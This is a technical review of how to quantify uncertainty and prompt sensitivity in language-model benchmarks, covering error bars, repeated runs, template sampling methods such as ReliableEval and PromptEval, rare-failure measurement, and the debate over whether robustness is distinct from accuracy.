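Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of similar questions. The model has an average score on each question over many runs, and a single run lands above or below it by chance. The standard error measures how far the benchmark score is likely to be from the model's average over the larger set. With n questions and K runs of each, it is

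standard error = √((V + R / K) / n)

V is the variance of the questions' average scores, so it is large when the model scores well on some questions and poorly on others. R is the variance between runs of the same question, averaged over the questions. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error.

Increasing K shrinks only the R term, so extra runs can never bring the standard error below √(V/n). In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so V is 1/12 and R is 1/6. The table applies these values to a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

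| Runs per question | Answers needed | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 2 | 2,000 | ±2.5 points |
| 4 | 4,000 | ±2.2 points |
| 10 | 10,000 | ±2.0 points |
| Unlimited | – | ±1.8 points |

Going from four runs of 1,000 questions to ten requires 6,000 more answers and narrows the margin by a quarter of a point. Running 2,000 different questions once would give the same ±2.2 points as the four runs, with half as many answers. Repeated runs make sense mainly when the evaluator cannot get more questions.

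Some tasks need repeats far more than others. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) gave OpenAI models 41 data-science questions 100 times each. GPT-4o's scores on easy data-preparation questions did not vary at all. Its scores on hard questions about fitting predictive models varied as much as the scale allows. Those runs split almost evenly between success and failure, so Ni and colleagues compare a single run to a coin toss.

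Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove R. At temperature zero, a model will always be right on a true-or-false question that it otherwise gets right 60% of the time, and always wrong on one that it otherwise gets right 40% of the time. In the example above, V would rise from 1/12 to 1/4, and the margin would stay at ±3.1 points however many runs the evaluator did. The lower temperature can also change the average score.

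A more common mistake is to count every answer as a separate question. Ten runs of 1,000 questions produce 10,000 answers, and a formula that treats them as independent gives a margin of ±1.0 point when the true margin is ±2.0. Ten paraphrases of each question cause the same problem. The simplest remedy is to average the answers to each question and calculate the margin from those averages. Miller found a similar effect on DROP, where many questions share a passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

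The formula also becomes unreliable on small tests. If a model answers all 50 questions correctly, the estimated standard error is zero, even though the model could still fail on other questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against such error bars on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

When two models answer the same questions, the evaluator should calculate the difference on each question and put the error bar on the average difference. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation cancels out. Detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time takes 727 questions if the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and there is no run-to-run variation. Miller gives 969 because the calculation uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference, which is 1/12 under these assumptions. With ordinary run-to-run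 variation and one run per question, the test needs about 3,600 questions.

GPQA Diamond, a widely used test, has only 198 difficult graduate-level questions. On the same assumptions, it can reliably detect differences of about 13 points with one run per question and 7 points with ten. Even unlimited runs would not make it reliable for differences much below 6 points. In line with this, *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) ran models repeatedly on GPQA Diamond and found that its measure of ranking instability ranged from 10% to 42% across pairs of models.

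### Why more questions cannot fix a bad template

If each question has its own paraphrases, the gains and losses from rewording partly cancel over a long test, as they did for Faghih and colleagues. An evaluator who wants the average over wordings should then run ten paraphrases of each question once each, rather than the original ten times. This averages out the effects of both wording and chance, whereas repeating the original averages out only chance. Separating the two effects still requires repeated runs of one wording.

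A template, by contrast, applies to every question, so if it lowers the model's score by three points, it does so whether the test has 100 questions or 10,000. In the invented example below, an evaluator can collect 10,000 answers. V and R are the same as before, and the model's score has a standard deviation of three points across templates.

| How the evaluator spends 10,000 answers | 95% margin of error |
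|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, one template, ten runs | ±6.2 points |
| 10,000 questions, one template | ±6.0 points |
| 100 questions, each under 100 templates | ±5.7 points |
| 1,000 questions, each under ten templates | ±2.7 points |
| 10,000 questions, each under one of 100 templates at random | ±1.1 points |

Spreading the templates over different questions gives by far the most precise average. But it measures each template's own score only roughly, with a margin of about ±10 points, because each template gets only 100 questions.

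### ReliableEval

The right number of templates depends on how much scores vary between them, which the evaluator does not know at the start. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, propose a way to estimate it. They imagine the set of all meaning-preserving versions of a benchmark's prompts and assume that every version is equally likely. They then ask about two "moments" of the model's scores over that set, the mean and the variance. A sample of n versions gives a reliable evaluation if, for both moments,

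P(|moment in the sample − moment in the full set| > ε) < δ

They suggest an ε of 0.01 and a δ of 0.1, so the sample average should be within one percentage point of the true average at least 90% of the time.

1. The evaluator chooses ε and δ.
2. The evaluator lists the features of the prompt that may change, such as the wording of the instruction or the order of the answer options.
3. The evaluator runs one inexpensive reference model under a large number of random versions, 100 in the published tests, and treats its results as the truth. Software then draws many smaller samples from these results. The required number of versions is the smallest sample size at which 95% of samples come within ε, which is slightly stricter than the definition.
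4. The evaluator runs every model under that many random versions and reports the distribution of its scores.

Lior and colleagues tested five models on GPQA Diamond, MMLU and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For the two multiple-choice benchmarks, they varied the instruction, the order and labels of the options, and the separators between them. For SimpleQA, they varied the instruction, the worked examples and the "Question:" and "Answer:" markers, and drew a new set of 1,000 questions each time. The table shows each model's mean score and, in brackets, the approximate standard deviation across versions, calculated from the published variances.

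| Model | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% (3) | 47% (2) | 85% (under 1) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% (3) | 27% (1) | 79% (1) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% (7) | 37% (1) | 75% (6) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43% (2) | 37% (7) | 86% (under 1) |
| Grok-3 | 47% (2) | 43% (1) | 86% (1) |

Lior and colleagues conclude that even leading models are substantially sensitive to prompts, and that a tester could often pick a prompt to support the ranking they wanted. The evidence is strong for only some of these results. As with *GSM-Symbolic*, part of the variation may be chance. Even if no format were better than another overall, GPT-4o's score on GPQA could have a variance of up to 0.41 × 0.59 / 198, or 0.0012, which is more than the measured 0.0009. The GPQA variances for Llama, Claude and Grok are also no larger than chance could produce. On SimpleQA, drawing different questions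 each time could account for nearly all of the variation in every model except Claude.

By contrast, the variance is about five times what chance would produce for DeepSeek-V3 on GPQA and about 21 times for Claude on SimpleQA, so some versions of the prompt must have lowered these models' scores on many questions at once. Chance has less effect on MMLU results because each test used the same 5,700 questions, and the results for DeepSeek, Llama and Grok also vary more than chance would explain.

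The number of versions needed is proportional to the variance. By the usual formula, keeping the GPQA average within one point 90% of the time takes about 8 versions for Grok-3, 27 for Llama-3.3-70B and 138 for DeepSeek-V3. A number estimated from Llama-3.3-70B would be far too small for DeepSeek-V3. Lior and colleagues found that the small Llama-3.1-8B gives a safe upper estimate for Llama-3.3-70B, but both models are from the same family.

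Two details of the method can also give false reassurance. The reference set has only 100 versions, so the recommended number can never exceed 100, even for a model like DeepSeek. An ε of 0.01 is also far too loose for the variance, because the largest variance in the study was 0.0051 and an estimate of zero would have counted as accurate. An evaluator who cares about variation between prompts needs a separate, much smaller ε for the variance.

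The method is fairly cheap for short answers. The full set of 100 versions requires about 690,000 answers across the three benchmarks, and Llama-3.3-70B, the reference model, cost $420 to run. GPT-4o cost $100, and the other three models cost $60 each. An evaluator who cannot afford the recommended number of versions can run fewer and report a wider margin.

### Ten versions of each question in LALA

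*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to long written answers. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote its 236 questions. One question is why an ambiguous remark in a conversation can mean two opposite things. Human experts marked one answer per question from each of 17 models. For a second run, the language model Qwen3 14B reworded the questions, and it and another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, marked the new answers.

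Fourteen questions had no acceptable rewording. The other 222 had up to ten versions each, for a total of 2,131 versions and 36,227 answers from the 17 models. Foster and colleagues averaged the marks within each question before averaging across questions, so each question counted equally regardless of how many versions it had.

The human ranking from the original run and Sol's ranking from the reworded run were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.988. Thirteen of the 17 models kept the same place, and Claude Fable 5 came first in both. The average score was about six points lower in the reworded run. Because the judge and the answers both changed, this gap does not show the effect of the rewording alone.

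The extra versions may also have made the comparisons more precise. DeepSeek V3 beat its base version in both runs, and the 95% interval for its lead narrowed from 9.9 points wide in the original run to 6.0 in the reworded one. In Miller's example, ten answers per question would narrow an interval by a similar proportion, although Sol's lower marks may have contributed to the narrowing here.

Repetition was most informative on individual questions. On one about Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot, all 17 answers to the original wording scored zero. Across ten wordings, Sol gave zero to 168 of 170 answers and partial credit to the other two. An unlucky wording is therefore a poor explanation for the low scores, although a strict reference answer could still be part of the reason.

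### PromptEval

A few answers per template can be enough to estimate the average score across templates, but finding the median or the scores of the worst 5% requires a reasonable estimate for each template. Testing 100 templates in full requires 100 times as many answers as an ordinary test with one template. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates all 100 scores from a small fraction of those answers.

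It borrows a model from school testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who answered different questions. In its simplest form, called the Rasch model, each template has a quality q and each question has a difficulty d, and

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(q − d)</sup>)

PromptEval relates the chance of a correct answer to the template's quality and the question's difficulty. With a template of quality 1, for example, the model under test has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2.

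1. The evaluator fixes a pool of templates and a budget of answers.
2. Software picks pairs of template and question so that each template, and each question, appears about equally often.
3. The model under test answers only those pairs, and the evaluator marks each answer right or wrong.
4. Software finds the qualities and difficulties that best fit the marks. This takes a few seconds on a laptop.
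5. For each template, software adds the real marks to the predicted chances on the questions that template did not get, then divides by the number of questions.
6. Sorting the estimated scores gives the median and the other percentiles.

Suppose the evaluator has 100 templates and 100 questions but can collect only 200 answers. Each template gets two answers, so its plain average can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. PromptEval can give a better estimate because it adjusts for how hard those two questions were, which it estimates from the answers under other templates. More elaborate versions, which generally worked best, also use features of the template's text, so that answers under one template help estimate accuracy under similar ones.

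Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, BIG-bench Hard and LMENTRY, where they already had the answers for every pair. About 200 answers, or 1% of the total, were usually enough to estimate the median accurately, but the 5th and 95th percentiles required more. On MMLU, they tried using as many answers as one to four ordinary tests would require, and they report that two tests' worth gave accurate percentiles across 100 templates.

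They also varied the instructions given to an LLM judge that compared the answers of four models. Using 2% of the possible judgments, the version with text features estimated each model's 100 scores with an average error of 1.2 to 1.4 points, measured after sorting the true and estimated scores. Plain averages of the same judgments were off by 6.5 to 7.7 points. The choice of judge instructions changed the ranking of the four models in 36% of cases.

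PromptEval's estimates assume that a better template helps on every question. If a template helped with algebra and hurt with geometry, a single quality figure would not show this. The proof that PromptEval converges on the right answer assumes that its model of template qualities and question difficulties is correct, and that the numbers of templates and questions keep growing. PromptEval also needs answers marked right or wrong, so the evaluator has to convert partial credit. Its advantage over plain averages shrank with only 20 templates. It also estimates worst-case accuracy poorly, because that depends on exactly which templates fail on which questions.

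Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator still has to choose the pool of prompts. They suggest reading the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve and the 5th as what an inexperienced user might get. This interpretation holds only if the pool resembles the prompts these people write. The 100 MMLU templates in the study differed in separators, spacing and similar details, which few users would think about.

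Their MMLU data also show where a large set of templates is worth running. Over the whole benchmark, Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the best of 15 models under every template. Within single subjects, most models had an average spread of about ten points between their best and worst templates. The best and worst of 100 scores are typically about five standard deviations apart, so a ten-point spread implies a standard deviation of roughly two points.

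### What DOVE showed about cheaper sampling

Checking methods like these requires complete data. In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) published more than 250 million answers from five small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They took 100 questions from each of 78 multiple-choice datasets and varied five features of the prompt: six styles of option label, seven separators, six option orders, 13 instructions, and either no worked examples or five. These combine into 6,552 versions of every question. The work took about 5,000 GPU hours, which would cost more than $25,000 to rent.

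One model's accuracy on HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. One of the option orders always put the correct answer first, so the position bias that Alzahrani and colleagues found could have caused much of that range.

Habba and colleagues used the data to compare ways of finding a good prompt from a limited number of model answers. Choosing each feature separately (the label style with the highest average score, then the separator with the highest average, and so on) worked better than trying some complete prompts and keeping the one with the highest score. Picking the best complete prompt became reliable only after tens of millions of answers.

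Prompts without worked examples allow 3,276 combinations of settings, but there are only 32 individual settings. If an evaluator collects 1,000 answers under random combinations, each label style gets about 167 answers and each instruction about 77, while most combinations get none. Estimating the effect of each setting, rather than each combination, works as long as the features act mostly independently. PromptEval relies on a similar assumption about template and question.

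Worked examples in the prompt also made scores less sensitive to the other changes, so fewer versions may be enough when a test includes them. The reduction was small on some datasets, and scores still varied widely. The answers to some questions were always right or always wrong, whichever version was used. Extra wordings add no information about those questions, but an evaluator has to try a few to identify them.

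### Failures too rare to sample

All of these methods are meant to give a margin of about a point, which is too wide for a system that must almost never fail. "Five-nines" reliability means 99.999% correct, or one failure in 100,000 answers. A model that fails once in 10,000 answers fails ten times as often as that, yet it has a 37% chance of a perfect score on a test of 10,000 questions.

Even a perfect score on a large test doesn't rule out rare failures. If a model makes no mistakes in n independent answers, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing with that confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 answers without a failure. A model that is twice as good as required, failing on average once in 200,000 answers, would pass that test only about 22% of the time.

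Measuring the rate takes more still. When failures are rare, the standard error is close to √(p/n), where p is the failure rate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate the sample needed to measure a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million:

n = p / (standard error)² = 10<sup>−5</sup> / (10<sup>−6</sup>)² = 10,000,000

Collecting 10 million answers at one cent each would cost $100,000 for one model on one kind of question. Also, if one paraphrase in 1,000 changed the correct answer, errors from these faulty items would outnumber the model's real failures by about 100 to one.

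Kim and colleagues avoided faulty paraphrases by using nine arithmetic templates like those in *GSM-Symbolic*, each able to produce about 100,000 problems. They generated several solutions to each problem and counted a failure only when the majority answer was wrong, which excludes many one-off errors from the count.

The remaining failures clustered on a few values. In a problem about a juggler's golf balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On another template, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when the number for cups of water in a sugar-to-water ratio was 1. The model converted cups to teaspoons, which the problem did not call for.

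This pattern makes it possible to measure the failure rate with fewer runs. The software starts with random problems, records which values appear in the failures, and draws those values more often in the next round. After several rounds, it estimates the overall rate by giving each failure a weight that corrects for the uneven sampling. If the software draws a problem ten times as often as uniform sampling would, a failure on it counts one tenth as much. Some draws remain uniform, which keeps any single failure from getting an enormous weight.

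The method needed 156 times fewer answers than uniform sampling for the same precision in the best case, which was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. The reduction was much smaller elsewhere. For Qwen on another template, it was about fourfold with four solutions per problem and 16-fold with 16 solutions.

The method separated models that an ordinary benchmark would score as equal. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of problems and Qwen on 0.0614%, so both were more than 99.9% correct but Qwen failed 2.4 times as often. These failure rates are about one in 3,900 and one in 1,600, well above one in 100,000. Kim and colleagues left out model-template pairs with too few failures to measure. The sampler learns from the failures it finds, so it cannot learn when the first rounds contain none, which is most likely for the most reliable models.

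## Is robustness distinct from accuracy and question difficulty?

Asking every question in several wordings multiplies the number of answers a test must collect, which is worthwhile only if the extra answers provide information that accuracy does not. *Brittlebench* (2026) calls robustness "a distinct axis of model behavior", but *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model becomes robust on a task once it has mastered it, so researchers can spend less effort measuring robustness separately.

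### Losses under fifteen kinds of change

*Brittlebench* applies 15 perturbations to existing benchmarks. Six change characters or words, for example by adding typing errors or stray spaces. Three pad the question with quotation marks, spaces or blank lines. Three add context, such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and three paraphrase the question. The researchers tested two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families.

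The main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, GPQA, MathQA (mathematics problems) and LogiQA (logic puzzles). The researchers also used HumanEval and GSM8K but report those results for only two open models. The table shows six of the eight models. Each loss is the drop in percentage points under the most harmful perturbation in the group, averaged over the six benchmarks.

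| Model | Original accuracy | Characters and words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

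The paper's headline loss of about 21% comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 21.6 points when quotation marks surrounded the question. Its accuracy halved to 21.9%, roughly the level of guessing. Paraphrases, the change most like ordinary variation between users, did not lower the same model's accuracy.

Reporting the worst perturbation in each group makes the losses look larger than they usually are. Claude lost 6.5 points when the researchers inserted runs of spaces at random places in the question, but only 0.2 points when they put spaces around the punctuation.

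The GSM8K results are harder to interpret. Padding cut Qwen 3 32B's accuracy from 65% to 20%, while added context raised Llama 3.3 70B's by 12 points. But Faghih and colleagues measured Qwen 3 32B at 94% on the original GSM8K questions. The *Brittlebench* set-up had therefore probably lowered its accuracy by almost 30 points before any perturbation, so the further losses may not reflect worse arithmetic.

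One perturbation changed the ranking in 63% of cases, though this result covers only the six open models. The researchers measured the size of these changes with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings. In a ranking of six, swapping two adjacent models lowers it to 0.94. The average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and 0.63 for blank lines.

Spaces around punctuation changed the average accuracy of five of the six models by at most 0.3 points, so many of the resulting swaps in rank were probably between models with nearly equal accuracy. Blank lines affected the models unevenly, lowering Llama 3.1 70B's score by eight points but leaving Llama 3.3 70B's almost unchanged.

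Step-by-step reasoning reduced the accuracy loss only slightly. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without written reasoning under three of the word-level perturbations. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 89.2% without reasoning (2.8 points) and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it (2.4 points). These accuracies are higher than the 78.6% in the table partly because the researchers excluded questions where the software could not find an answer in the model's output.

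Errors rose by about a third in both cases. Reasoning made Claude more accurate, and the smaller loss in points is about what one would expect from a model that starts with fewer errors.

### Splitting the variance

To separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of the questions, the *Brittlebench* researchers split the variance of the marks into two parts. Every mark is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its distance from the model's overall average has two components:

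mark − overall average = (mark − question's average) + (question's average − overall average)

The next step is to square both sides and average over all the answers. Squaring also produces a term that multiplies the two brackets together, but this term averages out to zero because the marks for each question lie equally far above and below that question's own average. This leaves

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within questions

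If a model answers a share *a* of a question's variants correctly, the variance within that question is *a*(1 − *a*). This is zero when the model answers all or none of the variants correctly, and highest, at 0.25, when it answers half correctly. The brittleness score is the variance within questions divided by the total variance.

The table applies this to the invented model B, which answered four questions correctly under every wording, four under half of the wordings, and two under none.

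| Questions | Share correct (*a*) | Squared distance from 0.6 | *a*(1 − *a*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 5–8 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 9–10 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| **Average over ten questions** | **0.6** | **0.14** | **0.10** |

The total is 0.14 + 0.10 = 0.24, which matches the variance of a set of marks that are 60% correct (0.6 × 0.4). Model B's brittleness score is 0.10 / 0.24, or 42%. Model A's is zero because its marks never change with the wording.

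The variance within questions, 0.10, is also the difference between two probabilities. If one user asks B a question in a randomly chosen wording, the chance of a correct answer is 60%. If two users ask B the same question, each in a randomly chosen wording, the chance that both get a correct answer is 50%.

To score a model across several benchmarks, the researchers add up the variance within questions on all of them and divide by the sum of the total variances. Most of the open models scored around 50%. The commercial models scored lower, but still above 25%. The researchers also scored each benchmark across all the models, and the result was over 50% for MMLU and GPQA and lower for the other four.

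### What can raise a brittleness score

The most serious limit is that the researchers ran each variant only once. A model could be unaffected by wording but have a 50% chance of answering each of questions 5 to 8 correctly on each run. On a long test of such questions, it would get the same 42% as B.

A full analysis would split the variance into parts due to questions, wordings and runs. *Brittlebench* derives this split in an appendix, but using it requires repeated runs, so the paper describes its figure as an upper limit on the effect of the perturbations.

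Chance can account for much of the variance within questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured the same two sources of variation as Miller, questions and runs, and found that variation between runs was typically larger in comparisons between pairs of models. *Brittlebench* used settings meant to limit random variation, such as temperature zero for Claude, so chance probably accounts for less of the variance there.

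*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) used repeated runs to separate run-to-run variation from the effect of prompts. A test with one run per prompt would have mixed the two. Prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the models' ideas were, and run-to-run variation accounted for 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts accounted for 4% of the variance and run-to-run variation for 34%.

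The brittleness score is also a ratio, so it can rise when the questions become more alike in difficulty. The two invented models below are each tested on 100 questions, and each answers ten of them correctly with half of the wordings.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 50 questions | 90 questions |
| Correct under half of the wordings | 10 questions | 10 questions |
| Always wrong | 40 questions | 0 questions |
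| Mean accuracy | 55% | 95% |
| Variance within questions | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Total variance | 0.2475 | 0.0475 |
| **Brittleness score** | **10%** | **53%** |

D is as sensitive to wording as the other model and much more accurate, but its brittleness score is five times as high. A model that guesses at random would score close to 100%, because no question is harder for it than any other. Reports of the score should therefore include the variance within questions, which is 0.025 for both models.

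*Brittlebench* acknowledges part of this problem. It attributes the high scores of MMLU and GPQA to saturation, meaning that most models can now handle the questions about equally well. This is plausible for MMLU but less so for GPQA, where guessing is a more likely explanation, since Lior and colleagues measured Llama 3.3 70B at 38% on the hardest subset. The paper also notes that harsher perturbations would raise every score, so results can be compared only between models tested with the same set of perturbations.

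*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes only 2.7% of the variance on MMLU to prompt effects, but this figure concerns the uncertainty in the average score. Gains and losses on individual questions largely cancel out in that average, but they count fully in the *Brittlebench* calculation, which uses individual marks.

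Messing's prompt changes were also milder. The four versions kept the question and the answer format the same, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. That small range is relevant to someone comparing average scores, but the variance of individual marks matters more to a user who needs one correct answer.

### The case for relying on accuracy

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, at IBM, MIT and the Weizmann Institute, tested nine open models on six datasets that range from easy to very hard. The datasets are the IMDb film reviews, BoolQ, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and RewardBench, which asks which of two responses is better. The researchers drew 100 questions from each dataset and asked them under 24 configurations, which combined the following choices:

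- two wordings of the prompt
- two or four worked examples
- no added noise, spaces replaced by another character such as a tab, or random text at both ends of the prompt
- a temperature of 0.2 or 0.6

This produced almost 130,000 answers. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer, right or wrong, in all 24 configurations. The researchers chose this measure because it does not use the answer key, which keeps it as separate from accuracy as possible.

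Accuracy and consistency were still closely related. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency across combinations of model and dataset, and each extra point of accuracy went with 1.05 extra points of consistency. But on IMDb, where every model was 95% to 97% accurate, the share of reviews on which a model gave the same answer throughout ranged from 81% to 94%.

To test whether high accuracy alone explains this consistency, the researchers calculated a random baseline, which is the chance of 24 correct answers in a row if every answer has the same chance of being correct. A model with 97% accuracy would get all 24 right on 48% of questions (0.97<sup>24</sup>), and a model with 80% accuracy would do so on only 0.5%. All the models were far more consistent than this baseline.

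The researchers found further support in ToRR, a benchmark of tasks that involve reading tables. They had all worked on it the year before. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *The Mighty ToRR*, tested 14 models on ten datasets, with 100 questions from most of them. They wrote each table in seven text formats, such as HTML and JSON, and either left it as it was or applied one of four changes, such as shuffling the rows. This gave 35 versions of each question. Their robustness figure is

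robustness = 1 − average over questions of (highest score − lowest score)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest robustness, 0.70, and an average performance of 0.50. In 2025 the researchers concluded that even strong models were brittle, while in 2026 they emphasised that better models were also more robust, with a correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness. On questions about Wikipedia tables, most models scored 80% to 90% and had a robustness of roughly 0.75. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, models typically scored 40% and had a robustness of 0.5.

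Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mainly on how well a model can do the task. They expect robustness to improve on its own as models get better, and suggest that researchers put less emphasis on measuring it. They also consider current models ready for use on older tasks that benchmark developers have abandoned as too easy.

Even if they are right, testing several formats can also make model rankings more reliable. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that rankings based on a single table format agreed poorly with one another, and that testing 50 questions in two formats gave rankings about as reliable as testing 100 questions in one. Extra formats can therefore help even an evaluator who is interested only in accuracy.

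### What the correlation leaves out

The random baseline assumes that every question is equally hard, which is never true of a real test. The three invented models below all have 80% accuracy, and none of them is affected by wording.

| How the model behaves | Questions with 24 identical answers |
|---|---|
| Has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly | 0.5% |
| Always answers half the questions correctly, and has a 60% chance on the rest | 50% |
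| Always answers the same 80% correctly, and repeats its mistakes on the rest | 100% |

The random baseline describes only the first model. The other two exceed it by a wide margin because some questions are easier for them than others. Beating the baseline therefore shows only that difficulty varies between questions, not that robustness emerges with mastery. The table also shows that accuracy alone does not determine consistency.

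A strong correlation between accuracy and consistency is partly built into the measure. A question counts as consistent if the model gives the same answer 24 times, whether right or wrong. The share of questions with 24 correct answers can't exceed the model's accuracy, so a model with 45% accuracy can reach high consistency only if it also gives the same wrong answer 24 times on many questions.

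The choice of datasets strengthens the correlation further. The models averaged 97% on IMDb and 45% on GPQA, and about 87% of the variance in the published accuracies lies between datasets. The 92.4% figure therefore mainly reflects that models change their answers more on hard tests than on easy ones. Someone choosing a model usually wants to know instead whether two models with similar accuracy on the same task are equally robust.

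Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report an exception in OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which were within a point of each other on BoolQ, at about 94% accuracy. The larger model gave the same answer throughout on 78% of questions, and the smaller one on 56%. The published slope and accuracies imply that most results lie within about six points of the regression line, so a 22-point gap is unusually large. It is also too large to be explained by which 100 questions the researchers sampled. On MMLU, the two models were six points apart in accuracy, and the paper gives the difference in their robustness as 40%.

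The correlation between performance and robustness in ToRR also varies widely by dataset, which the overall figure doesn't show. Across the 14 models, the published scores give a correlation of 0.98 for the Wikipedia questions and −0.1 for FinQA.

One model causes most of that difference. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest FinQA score of the 14 models, 4%, and the highest robustness, 0.63, because a model that always fails a question has no gap between its highest and lowest scores on it. Without that model, the correlation is 0.6. Ackerman and colleagues' measure has the same weakness, and they found that IBM's Granite 13B Instruct was among their most robust models despite its lower average accuracy.

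Like *Brittlebench*, the study also ran each configuration only once, so it cannot separate the effect of the prompt from chance. The choice of wording, noise or temperature had little effect on average accuracy, and the researchers suggest that all these changes act as arbitrary noise. But averages can stay the same while individual answers change. Much of the inconsistency might have appeared even if the researchers had repeated one configuration 24 times.

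The advice about deployment goes further than the evidence. On IMDb, the easiest dataset, the models gave more than one answer to 6% to 19% of the reviews. This may be acceptable for summarising customer feedback, but it is a weak basis for calling a model reliable in healthcare, where the researchers say robustness matters as much as accuracy.

### Comparing models of equal accuracy

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on both disputed points in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*. They first tested whether wording matters more than chance. Four models answered about 400 questions from three benchmarks, with seven wordings of each question and five runs per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings of a question were more likely to receive different marks than two answers to the same wording. The exception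 was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it answered only about 1% of questions correctly.

On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen 3 8B's marks differed in 6.6% of pairs with the same wording and in 17.2% of pairs with different wordings. By the same reasoning as in the variance split, chance accounts for 6.6 / 17.2, or 38%, of this model's variation within questions, and wording accounts for the other 62%. A *Brittlebench* score would have attributed all of this variation to wording. These runs used a temperature of 0.7, and chance had a smaller effect at temperature zero.

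The researchers then compared accuracy with worst-case accuracy, which they call the reliable share. They used five benchmarks, with up to 21 models on each and at least five wordings of every question. The models ranked similarly on both measures, with a Kendall's tau of 0.83 to 0.93 depending on the benchmark. This supports the view that accuracy is a good guide when models are far apart.

Accuracy was a much poorer guide to which model had the larger reliable share when the models' accuracies were close. Among 164 pairs of models with accuracies within three points of each other, the more accurate model had the smaller reliable share in 40 pairs, or 24%. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of those 40. On GSM8K, four models within 2.8 points of each other in accuracy had reliable shares up to 11 points apart.

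Models with almost the same accuracy averaged over wordings can still differ in robustness. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same mean accuracy on MMLU over all wordings, but Llama 3 8B was 10 percentage points more likely to answer correctly under all of five randomly chosen wordings, and 9 points less likely to answer correctly under at least one of them. Llama 3 8B would be the better choice where every user has to get a correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B would be better where users can rephrase a question until they get a correct answer and can recognise that it is correct.

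A change in accuracy can also hide a larger change in robustness. When Faghih and colleagues turned on the Qwen 3 models' built-in reasoning, accuracy on MMLU fell by an average of 3 points and the reliable share fell by 10.9 points. Reasoning therefore does not help every model, though it helped Claude slightly in *Brittlebench*.

The earlier study by the same group shows that whether robustness is distinct from accuracy and question difficulty depends on the task. Faghih and colleagues recorded how often a model's result on a question changed with the wording. On SimpleQA, each result was correct, incorrect or not attempted.

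| Model | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: questions with mixed results | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: questions with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 83.1% | 31.7% | 1.1% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.9% | 28.5% | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 90.8% | 23.1% | 1.7% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 15.1% | 38.3% | 29.7% |

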